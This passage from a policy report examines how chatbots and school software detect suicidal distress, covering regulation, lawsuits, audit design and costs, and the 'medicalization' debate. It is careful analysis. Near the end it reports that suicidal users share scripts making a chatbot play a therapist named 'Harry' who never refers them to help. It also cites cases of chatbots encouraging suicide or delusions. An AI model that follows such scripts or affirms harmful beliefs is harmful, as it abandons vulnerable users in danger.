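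OpenAI could fix much of this without giving up control. It could ask the council to publish its advice on each important change to the triggers, including any dissent, and say whether the company followed it. Some members might then be less frank, and a published dissent could help a plaintiff's lawyer in a lawsuit over a death. But the public can't rely on the council as a check if it can only advise in private.

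### Wellness product or medical device

A medical regulator might be a stronger check, but American law lets most of these systems avoid one. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The act exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by the maker's claims, so an app that promises to help people relax can be exempt, but the same app would be a device if its maker advertised it as a treatment for depression.

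A break reminder is clearly a wellness feature, and software sold to clinics to screen patients for depression is much more likely to be a medical device. Suicide detection in a general chatbot is harder to classify. Suicidal thoughts are a symptom of several disorders, but companies present detection as a safety feature of a product sold for other purposes, rather than a diagnostic tool.

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. It focused on products that would offer something like therapy to patients, such as people with depression. Under the FDA's revised guidance, issued in January 2026, whether a product counts as a general wellness product still depends on its maker's intended use and on whether its risk is low. Neither the meeting nor the guidance required companies like OpenAI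 to prove that their chatbots detect crises accurately.

States have also begun to regulate the same boundary. Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental-health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Adam's Law in California goes further for children, requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device. Yet the law relies on companies to determine whether a child is about to attempt suicide, so lawmakers evidently don't regard that judgment as a diagnosis.

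Device regulation would help because a maker usually has to state what its software detects and in whom, and provide evidence that it works for that purpose. But a chatbot company can change its models every few weeks, and a slow approval process might delay a correction after a missed crisis. Regulation might also lead some companies to stop trying to detect crises, since a chatbot that doesn't try is even less likely to count as a device.

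### European rules on health data and emotion

A company's claims matter less under European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data to include personal data about a person's mental health if the data reveal their health status. A score that marks a named user as suicidal probably fits this definition even if no doctor produced it, so Facebook's decision to leave the EU out of its system was understandable.

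A company needs a specific legal ground to process health data, such as explicit consent. Protecting someone's life is another ground, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. An adult typing to a chatbot usually can consent, so a company can't easily use this ground to scan everyone's messages. OpenAI's Trusted Contact fits the consent ground well because users sign up in advance. Scanning that users can't turn off is harder to justify, although a company might argue for a different ground, such as a public interest that EU or national law recognises.

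Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software like Gaggle, which scans what pupils write, would mostly fall outside the ban, while a system that detected sadness in their voices could fall within it. The distinction makes sense as a limit on hidden cameras and microphones, but a diary entry can reveal far more about a pupil's state of mind than a tone of voice.

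Neither rule sets a threshold for detecting a crisis. The GDPR does require companies to assess the risks and proportionality of large-scale health data processing before they begin it. A proper assessment would have to consider false positives, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

### Which mistakes lead to lawsuits

In the United States, lawsuits put more pressure on companies than regulators do, and most of the pressure is to intervene more. OpenAI announced its distress routing within days of the Raines' lawsuit, and California later named a law after their son. The Associated Press reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

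A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. If one missed crisis in 10,000 led to a lawsuit costing the company $10 million, each missed crisis would cost it an average of $1,000. In the hypothetical example at the start of this report, lowering the threshold added about 400 needless flags for each additional crisis found. Lowering it would therefore save the company money as long as each needless flag cost it less than $2.50. A helpline notice that mildly annoys someone probably costs the company far less. A needless police visit can place a heavy burden on the person and the police, but almost none of it falls on the company.

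Chatbot laws mostly add to this pressure. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". That threshold may be sensible, but it would exclude most of the harm from false alarms, such as when a teenager has an embarrassing conversation with a parent or stops confiding in anyone.

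Some legal risks discourage needless alerts and monitoring. A needless parent alert that puts a child in danger could violate Adam's Law, and a company's risk assessment must consider "highly offensive" intrusions on privacy. In Europe, GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Lawrence students' lawsuit could make American schools more cautious about scanning pupils' work, but its constitutional claims apply to public bodies, so they wouldn't help a ChatGPT user with a complaint against a private company.

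A company may also fear that its detection system will produce evidence against it. OpenAI's position after Tumbler Ridge was much worse because employees had seen the killer's conversations and decided not to report them. If nobody had looked, the families would have had a weaker argument that the company knew. This could discourage companies from using human reviewers or keeping records. They would then know less about the crises they miss, and nobody would be better protected from false alarms. Rules that require records, as Adam's Law does in some cases, partly counteract this.

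Lawmakers could reduce the pressure on companies to flag too many users by protecting a company from liability for a missed crisis if it met a published standard for both missed crises and false alarms. This would be a mistake unless the error rates were independently checked, because a company could meet the standard by testing on easy messages and then avoid responsibility for deaths.

### What an audit could measure

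Adam's Law requires independent audits of companion chatbots that allow child users, the first by January 2029 and then every two years. The auditor must describe the company's safety policies, whether the company followed them, and any testing it did to see whether they worked. An audit could reveal error rates if the company had measured them, but the law doesn't require that measurement. The company keeps the full report unless the attorney general requests it with good cause, and the public sees only a "high-level summary".

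Earlier proposals would have given more people access to audit results. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a Californian proposal from January, would have sent independent audit reports to the state. AB 2023, a companion bill to Adam's Law, at one stage required annual audits and would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised data from them, according to the California Legislature. Adam's Law gives researchers no such access. In September 2026, California's governor signed a separate law that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. It would bar auditors from negotiating for a job with the company they are auditing, according to the California Legislature.

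Independent auditors won't help much if they check only whether a company followed its own policies. A useful audit would also measure errors against a definition of crisis that the company didn't write. Otherwise, a broad enough trigger would make almost every flag count as correct.

Checking the flags is the simplest part. Three clinicians could each review the same random sample of 1,000 flags, with enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them. This would estimate the positive predictive value to within about three percentage points, but the auditors should also report how often the clinicians disagreed.

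Missed crises are much more expensive to find. If one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts and the software misses a tenth of these, about one message in 20,000 is a missed crisis. Clinicians would have to read about 2 million random messages to find 100 of them. They could find many more, for less money, among messages that scored just below the threshold. They would still need a random sample of the rest, because the software can give a very low score to someone who is in danger but never uses the expected words.

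The costs below assume that clinicians charge $150 an hour and spend five minutes on each flag but only 20 seconds on each unflagged message:

| What the audit checks | What clinicians read | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many flags are right | 1,000 flags, three clinicians each | 250 | $37,500 |
| Crises just below the threshold | 10,000 messages, one clinician each | 56 | about $8,300 |
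| Crises among all other messages | 60,000 messages, one clinician each | 333 | about $50,000 |

The total is about $96,000, not counting secure computers, statisticians and the auditors' time. That is less than a third of what Vancouver's school district paid for three years of Gaggle.

The last sample would give only a rough answer. If the clinicians found no crises in 60,000 messages, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one message in 20,000 contained one, but the software might still be missing about a tenth of all crises. Reducing that uncertainty to about 1% would take ten times as many messages and cost around $500,000.

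Auditors could also test directly for threshold creep. Whenever a company changed its trigger, it would run the old and new versions on the same stored messages and publish how many more people the new one flagged. The same three clinicians would then read a sample of the additional flags, which would cost about $19,000 for 500 flags. This test would have shown whether the trigger for OpenAI's router widened in September 2025, which neither Lex nor The Decoder could establish from outside.

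The greater problem is privacy, because an audit of missed crises requires strangers to read messages from people whom the software never flagged. Auditors could remove names and ask for volunteers, but people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and someone hiding suicidal thoughts seems especially likely to refuse. Invented test messages avoid these problems and cost very little, but they have the same weaknesses as the existing benchmarks. The best compromise is probably to use volunteers' messages for the main estimate and invented ones to check hard cases, such as grief and fiction.

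Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032. This presumably includes most makers of companion apps, the kind of product that performed worst in the tests by Liao and colleagues. A $100,000 audit could be a heavy burden for a small company, but the exemption leaves some of the riskiest chatbots unchecked for years. New York already puts the fines from its 2025 chatbot law into a suicide prevention fund. California could similarly use its penalties to pay for audits of the small companies whose products seem most dangerous.

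## Whether "medicalization" is the right description

Even an auditor who measured every error would still have to decide what kind of practice distress detection is. If it medicalizes distress, the history of diagnosis suggests where it may go wrong. The argument that it repeats that history has four premises:

1. The systems sort ordinary talk into clinical categories.
2. Those categories tend to widen.
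3. Widening them serves whoever sets them.
4. People labelled in error come to harm.

Only the first premise is about whether the term "medicalization" applies, and Conrad meant the term neutrally. The criticism depends on the other three, so someone could agree that the term applies without accepting the criticism.

Researchers appear to have published little in 2025 or 2026 that explicitly applies the concept of medicalization to chatbots. *How Chatbots Deepen the Mental Health Crisis* comes close. This essay, published on Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, argues that chatbots recast distress as a technical problem and draw attention away from its social and economic causes. That complaint would be fair about Owasso's schools, which scanned pupils' writing but, according to federal investigators, neglected some families' reports of harassment. However, the essay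 is about people who turn to chatbots for support, not software that detects distress. Most of the evidence on the four premises therefore comes from research on psychiatry and mental-health awareness, and may not apply to AI.

### Ordinary talk and clinical categories

The systems do read ordinary talk. Most mental-health use of chatbots looks like everyday emotional conversation rather than an explicit request for help, according to *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), epocrates' clinician summary of a *JAMA Network Open* article. A patient who mentions "talking to AI" might mean anything from venting to disclosing a crisis.

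The software does not always apply a clinical category. Psychosis and mania, for which OpenAI has a separate taxonomy, are plainly psychiatric. Gaggle's alerts for nudity and bullying concern school discipline. Suicidal intent is harder to classify because it is both a symptom and, as Toomey argued in Facebook's defence, an emergency.

The software also checks everyone's messages but labels very few of them, which looks more like monitoring than medicine. By OpenAI's estimates, a system that accurately detected signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania would flag fewer than 0.1% of messages.

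The premise is more convincing for milder troubles. Haslam and colleagues observe that psychologists increasingly treat "mental health" and "well-being" as the same thing. "Mental health" once meant mainly the absence of illness, and if it comes to mean feeling well, feeling low starts to look like illness. In a large database of word associations, people linked "well-being" with pleasant states but "mental health" mostly with illness and its treatment. OpenAI groups emotional reliance with suicide and psychosis as sensitive conversations, although being very attached to a chatbot isn't a recognised disorder.

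### Do the categories widen?

Horwitz and Wakefield made one of the best-known arguments that psychiatric categories are too broad. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (Xiao, Baes and colleagues, 2023) recounts how they argued that psychiatry had turned everyday sadness into major depression and later extended the argument to anxiety. Horwitz and Wakefield hold that the diagnostic threshold is so low that many people who meet it are reacting normally to events.

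The distinction between normal sadness and disorder matters for diagnosis but is less useful for detecting danger. A widower may be grieving normally, with no disorder, and still intend to kill himself tonight. Software that screened out normal grief would miss that risk.

From 1970 to 2018, the words writers used near "depression" and "anxiety" became more unpleasant and intense. Xiao and colleagues found this in both collections they studied, more than 133 million words of psychology abstracts and 500 million words of general American text, by scoring how unpleasant and intense people find the words within five places of each term. They had expected the scores to fall, because if the two terms have stretched to cover milder experiences, writers should increasingly use them near milder words.

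That result doesn't refute Horwitz and Wakefield. In the psychology abstracts, much of the rise for "anxiety" came from words like "disorder" and "symptom". Someone who calls a bad week "a symptom of an anxiety disorder" uses severe words for a mild experience, and this method can't distinguish that from a severe experience described in the same words. Xiao and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that people increasingly treat both states as illnesses.

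Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, ran a similar analysis on the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles. They found a clear rise in severity only for "depression", and it disappeared once they accounted for how closely each passage resembled writing about mental health. They also found that eight everyday words, including "sad", "worry" and "grief", increasingly appeared in passages resembling such writing. This second finding is closer to what Horwitz and Wakefield feared, though the newspaper may simply have covered mental health more.

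The evidence on formal diagnoses is mixed too. Successive editions of the DSM show no general loosening of criteria, so Haslam and colleagues suggest that new disorders may have expanded diagnosis more than lower thresholds for old ones did. Distress software seems to have followed the same pattern. Most documented additions are new kinds of case, such as mania in OpenAI's Model Spec and eating disorders in its alerts to parents. The clearest example of a lowered threshold is the looser test for reporting violence to the police.

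This record probably exaggerates the trend. Companies can announce new triggers as safety improvements, but they have less reason to mention raising a threshold, because that would look like a retreat on safety.

Criteria can also widen without anyone intending it. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students to judge whether statements about a person indicated mental illness. Students who saw fewer clear cases were more likely to count healthy and ambiguous statements as illness. Reviewers who check a chatbot's flags could shift their standards in the same way if most of the messages they see are harmless. Trained reviewers with written criteria may be more consistent than students. A company could easily check by putting the same messages back in their queue every few months to see whether their judgments change.

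### Who gains from a wider category

A drug maker profits from a wider diagnosis only if the people diagnosed take the drug. A platform that fears lawsuits over missed crises needs to show that it responded, so it has reason to spread cheap responses such as helpline notices and little reason to find out whether they helped. It also has reason to cut back responses that irritate paying customers, as Altman promised to do in October 2025. If platforms had the same incentives as drug makers, we would expect them to widen their interventions almost everywhere, which doesn't explain that promise.

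School vendors such as Gaggle are more like drug makers because they sell detection itself. A school board deciding whether to renew a contract may take a steady flow of alerts as proof that the software works. The VA has the opposite incentive, since every extra name on its list takes staff time. The premise about self-interest is therefore fairly strong for Gaggle, half true for OpenAI and false for the VA.

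Self-interest may not be the main reason concepts of illness widen, even in psychiatry. If experts were spreading these wider concepts to the public, psychologists' usage should change before everyday usage does. Haslam and colleagues describe a comparison of almost 800,000 psychology abstracts with general texts, which found very few cases in which everyday usage lagged behind. The wider concepts may have several sources in the culture at large. A classifier trained on users' reports could then absorb them even if its maker gained nothing.

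### What a label does to people

In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the "prevalence inflation hypothesis", which holds that efforts to raise awareness of mental health might increase the number of problems people report. Some people would recognise symptoms they had previously ignored, which is a benefit, but others would interpret mild distress as a disorder.

Bonell and colleagues, in criticising Andrews and Foulkes, interpreted them as arguing that many mental-health programmes for whole schools are harmful. In *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* (2026), Andrews and Foulkes reply that they said only that these programmes could have negative effects, and that the hypothesis still needs testing. They and their colleagues reviewed school programmes based on group cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness,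 and found that about 9% of interventions had at least one negative effect. Among high-quality studies, the figure was 33%.

Chance could account for some of these results. If a trial of a programme with no effect measured ten independent outcomes, it would have about a 22% chance of at least one statistically significant result in the harmful direction. But the figures are still a good reason to look for harm, which few companies seem to have done with distress alerts.

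*Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* tested a related explanation for rising rates, that people report more disorders because they feel less ashamed of them. It compared trends across English regions from 2009 to 2019 and found no support for that explanation. This is a reason not to dismiss the rise as a change in attitudes, although the study didn't directly test whether people overinterpret mild distress.

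*Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 215 young adults without a psychiatric diagnosis to one of three workshops. One covered attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and another covered sleep. The third also covered ADHD but began with a ten-minute lesson on how negative expectations can make healthy people mistake normal experiences for symptoms.

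The University of Toronto paper *ADHD awareness may increase false self-diagnosis among young adults* reports that in the group that received only the ADHD material, the share who rated themselves highly on self-diagnosis rose from 30% to 60%, and was still 50% a week later. Their reported symptoms didn't change. Adding the short lesson roughly halved the effect at first, and a week later the group that received it showed no clear difference from the sleep group.

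Some of these self-diagnoses may have been correct, because the trial enrolled people who scored up to 17 on a questionnaire where 14 usually indicates a risk of ADHD. The workshop was also much more persuasive than a chatbot's helpline notice, because it included a video by a well-known advocate and a writing exercise about the participants' own symptoms. Still, the trial suggests that companies could try telling users who seem merely sad that a bad week is not in itself an illness. Adding that sentence to a helpline notice might, however, discourage someone in real danger from calling.

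The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping" for a process in which people change in response to how others classify them, and those changes can in turn alter the classification. In *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*, Sandra and Inzlicht (2026) use the idea to explain how someone who comes to identify with anxiety may avoid stressful situations, which reinforces the symptoms. They expect social media and generative AI to amplify such effects, but cite no experiment with chatbots. They also concede that the long-term studies they cite didn't test whether this kind of feedback caused the harm. People who adopt a label may get worse because of the label or because they already had the illness.

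People can adopt a label only if they know about it. A veteran whose clinician tells him he has a raised statistical risk might come to see himself differently. The woman who wanted "it all to stop" may never learn that ChatGPT has a note about her, and if she doesn't, the note can't change how she sees herself. Telling people their scores would let them correct mistakes but could also lead them to adopt the label. It is probably better to show people what the system recorded without presenting it as a finding about who they are.

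There are already signs of looping, with people changing their behaviour to avoid being classified. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who tried Trusted Contact, says that suicidal people share scripts online that tell a chatbot to act as a therapist called Harry and never refer them to professionals. Companies might respond by treating such scripts as warning signs, and users might then write new ones. The people most determined to avoid help may be the hardest to detect.

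### The case for a wider net

A helpline notice does not name a disorder or prescribe treatment, so most of the research on labels applies to it only loosely. It applies better when a parent learns that her son showed "signs of acute distress", because she may then see him differently.

Diagnosing even a mild case can have good effects. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) asked 261 Americans to read about people with marginal symptoms, with or without a diagnosis. The labels raised average empathy from 3.15 to 3.43 on a five-point scale and made readers more likely to think the person needed professional treatment. But readers also thought the problems were more likely to last. These effects came mostly from the bipolar disorder label, perhaps because readers already took depression and anxiety seriously.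 In a second experiment with 684 people and three other disorders, labels again made treatment seem more necessary.

The participants judged strangers, so the study can't show how labels affect the people who receive them. It does suggest that the same belief can produce both the benefits and the drawbacks of medicalization. Readers who believe a problem is a real illness may blame the person less but also expect less of a recovery.

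The most serious objection to the complaint about overreach is that many people in danger get no help at all. Reavley, Jorm and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, cite estimates that more than half of people with common mental-health problems receive no formal support. They also surveyed 6,142 Australians, each of whom read about one person called Sam and was asked what, if anything, was wrong:

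| Sam's condition | Said "depression" |
|---|---|
| Well, with a family history of depression | 19.8% |
| Well, with a past history of depression | 31.3% |
| Some symptoms, below the diagnostic threshold | 47.7% |
| Major depression | 68.6% |
| Major depression with suicidal thoughts | 77.2% |

In the survey, almost half of the public applied the label "depression" to someone who didn't meet the criteria, and nearly a third did not apply it to someone who did. Some of those who missed the depression may have chosen another suitable description, such as "mental health problems", and asking what was "wrong" with Sam probably encouraged people to find something. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that society has simply become too quick to see illness.

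Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, suggest that the public has become better at recognising mental illness but may have become worse at recognising its absence. Lowering a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off. A survey at one point in time can't confirm such a change, but younger people in Reavley's study were more likely than the oldest to label two of the milder cases.

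Contrary to their expectations, Reavley and colleagues found that people who applied the label to mild cases were neither more distressed themselves nor less inclined to help themselves through things like exercise. People who used the label were more willing to see a professional or take medication, which could mean needless treatment for the milder versions of Sam and necessary treatment for the others. These findings weaken the fourth premise as a general claim about labels, but not for a woman whom the police take to hospital, because the response harms her whatever she thinks of the label.

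### Allen Frances on diagnosis and chatbots

The psychiatrist Allen Frances led the work on the DSM's fourth edition, then became one of the best-known critics of the fifth. He criticized "the medicalization of ordinary life" in the subtitle of his 2013 book. He might therefore seem likely to oppose software that screens everyday conversation for mental illness.

Frances wants chatbot companies to do much more to prevent harm. *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (*Psychiatric Times*, 2025), by Frances and Ramos, collects cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide, self-harm or delusions. It calls for safety tests before release, continuous monitoring and public reporting of harm, modeled on drug regulation. It blames the companies' pursuit of engagement, which would give a company a reason to flag too few people as distressed.

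Someone can consistently want doctors to stop treating ordinary sadness and chatbots to stop agreeing with users' delusions. Frances and Ramos think chatbots can support people with everyday stress or mild problems very well but are dangerous for those with severe illness.

Frances is a critic of diagnostic inflation, but he and Ramos want screening tools to "filter out" the people most vulnerable to a chatbot's flattery. Their list includes suicidal thoughts and psychosis, but also fanaticism, social isolation and conspiracy theories. A screen for social isolation would catch many lonely people who are in no danger. Frances's part in writing the list shows how easily people widen criteria when they are thinking about the worst cases, even if nobody profits.

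Three months later, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), an interview with Whiteside, described a better approach. Whiteside wants a chatbot to first work out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and then match its response to the urgency. She and other suicide-prevention experts have also urged companies to avoid "carceral responses", presumably meaning those that involve police or confinement. She says many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear losing control of their choices. A chatbot that followed this approach could detect mild distress without doing much about it, so a wide criterion for distress would do less harm.

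### Surveillance, liability and policing

If "medicalization" fits only partly, one of three other descriptions may fit better. Each leads to predictions that the others don't:

| Description | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicalization | New triggers follow clinical categories, and users start to describe themselves in clinical terms | OpenAI's taxonomies and physician advisers | Nobody has measured how flagged users describe themselves |
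| Surveillance | Operators collect and keep more data even when it helps nobody, and people who are never flagged censor themselves | Securly's risk scores; the Owasso pupil who stopped searching | Facebook said it deleted low scores within 30 days |
| Liability management | Criteria change after lawsuits and scandals, and companies count their responses but not their errors | ChatGPT's router; the police rules after Tumbler Ridge | The VA's programme |
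| Policing | People can't refuse the response, and the harm falls mostly on those whom police already treat worst | Facebook's wellness checks; Polk County's involuntary examinations | OpenAI's decision not to report suicidal users |

Surveillance and medicalization call for different responses when a flag turns out to be wrong. A doctor who rules out an illness would normally correct the record, while someone interested mainly in monitoring would keep the data in case it became useful. The three-year retention rule in Adam's Law looks more like surveillance, although lawmakers probably wanted to preserve evidence for lawsuits.

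If policing is the right description, the harms of distress detection should also differ by race. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* reports criticism that Facebook ignored anti-Black racism and the violence that people in distress, particularly people of colour, often face from police. If that criticism is right, a false positive would on average harm a Black user more than a white one, even if the software were wrong equally often about both groups. Comparing error rates between groups would miss this difference, and companies don't appear to have published the outcomes of police visits by race.

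Some proposals can be described as both medical care and policing. In December 2020 the administrator of the US suicide lifeline recommended that the government authorise systems to find every caller's exact location. An ambulance crew could use this to reach someone who had taken an overdose and passed out. But Leah Harris, a critic of the proposal, warned that it would entrench coercion in crisis services, since police could use the same information to arrive uninvited. People who knew this could happen might stop calling.

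For chatbots, liability management best explains the timing of ChatGPT's router and, at least in part, the timing of the looser police criteria. Medicalization better explains the content of the rules, because a company worried only about lawsuits wouldn't need to distinguish mania from emotional reliance. OpenAI borrowed these categories from medicine but didn't adopt the medical practice of following up with patients.

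A company's response to an audit could provide further evidence of whether clinical judgment or liability drives its chatbot's helpline notices. Suppose the audit showed that 95% of the notices went to people who were fine. A company guided by clinical judgment would probably check whether the notices help the other 5% and whether they harm the rest, then adjust them accordingly, whereas one concerned with liability would probably leave them alone as long as few users complained.

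No single description fits the schools, because the same words from a student may lead to a response from a counsellor during school hours, which is close to medicalization, or from the police on a weekend night.
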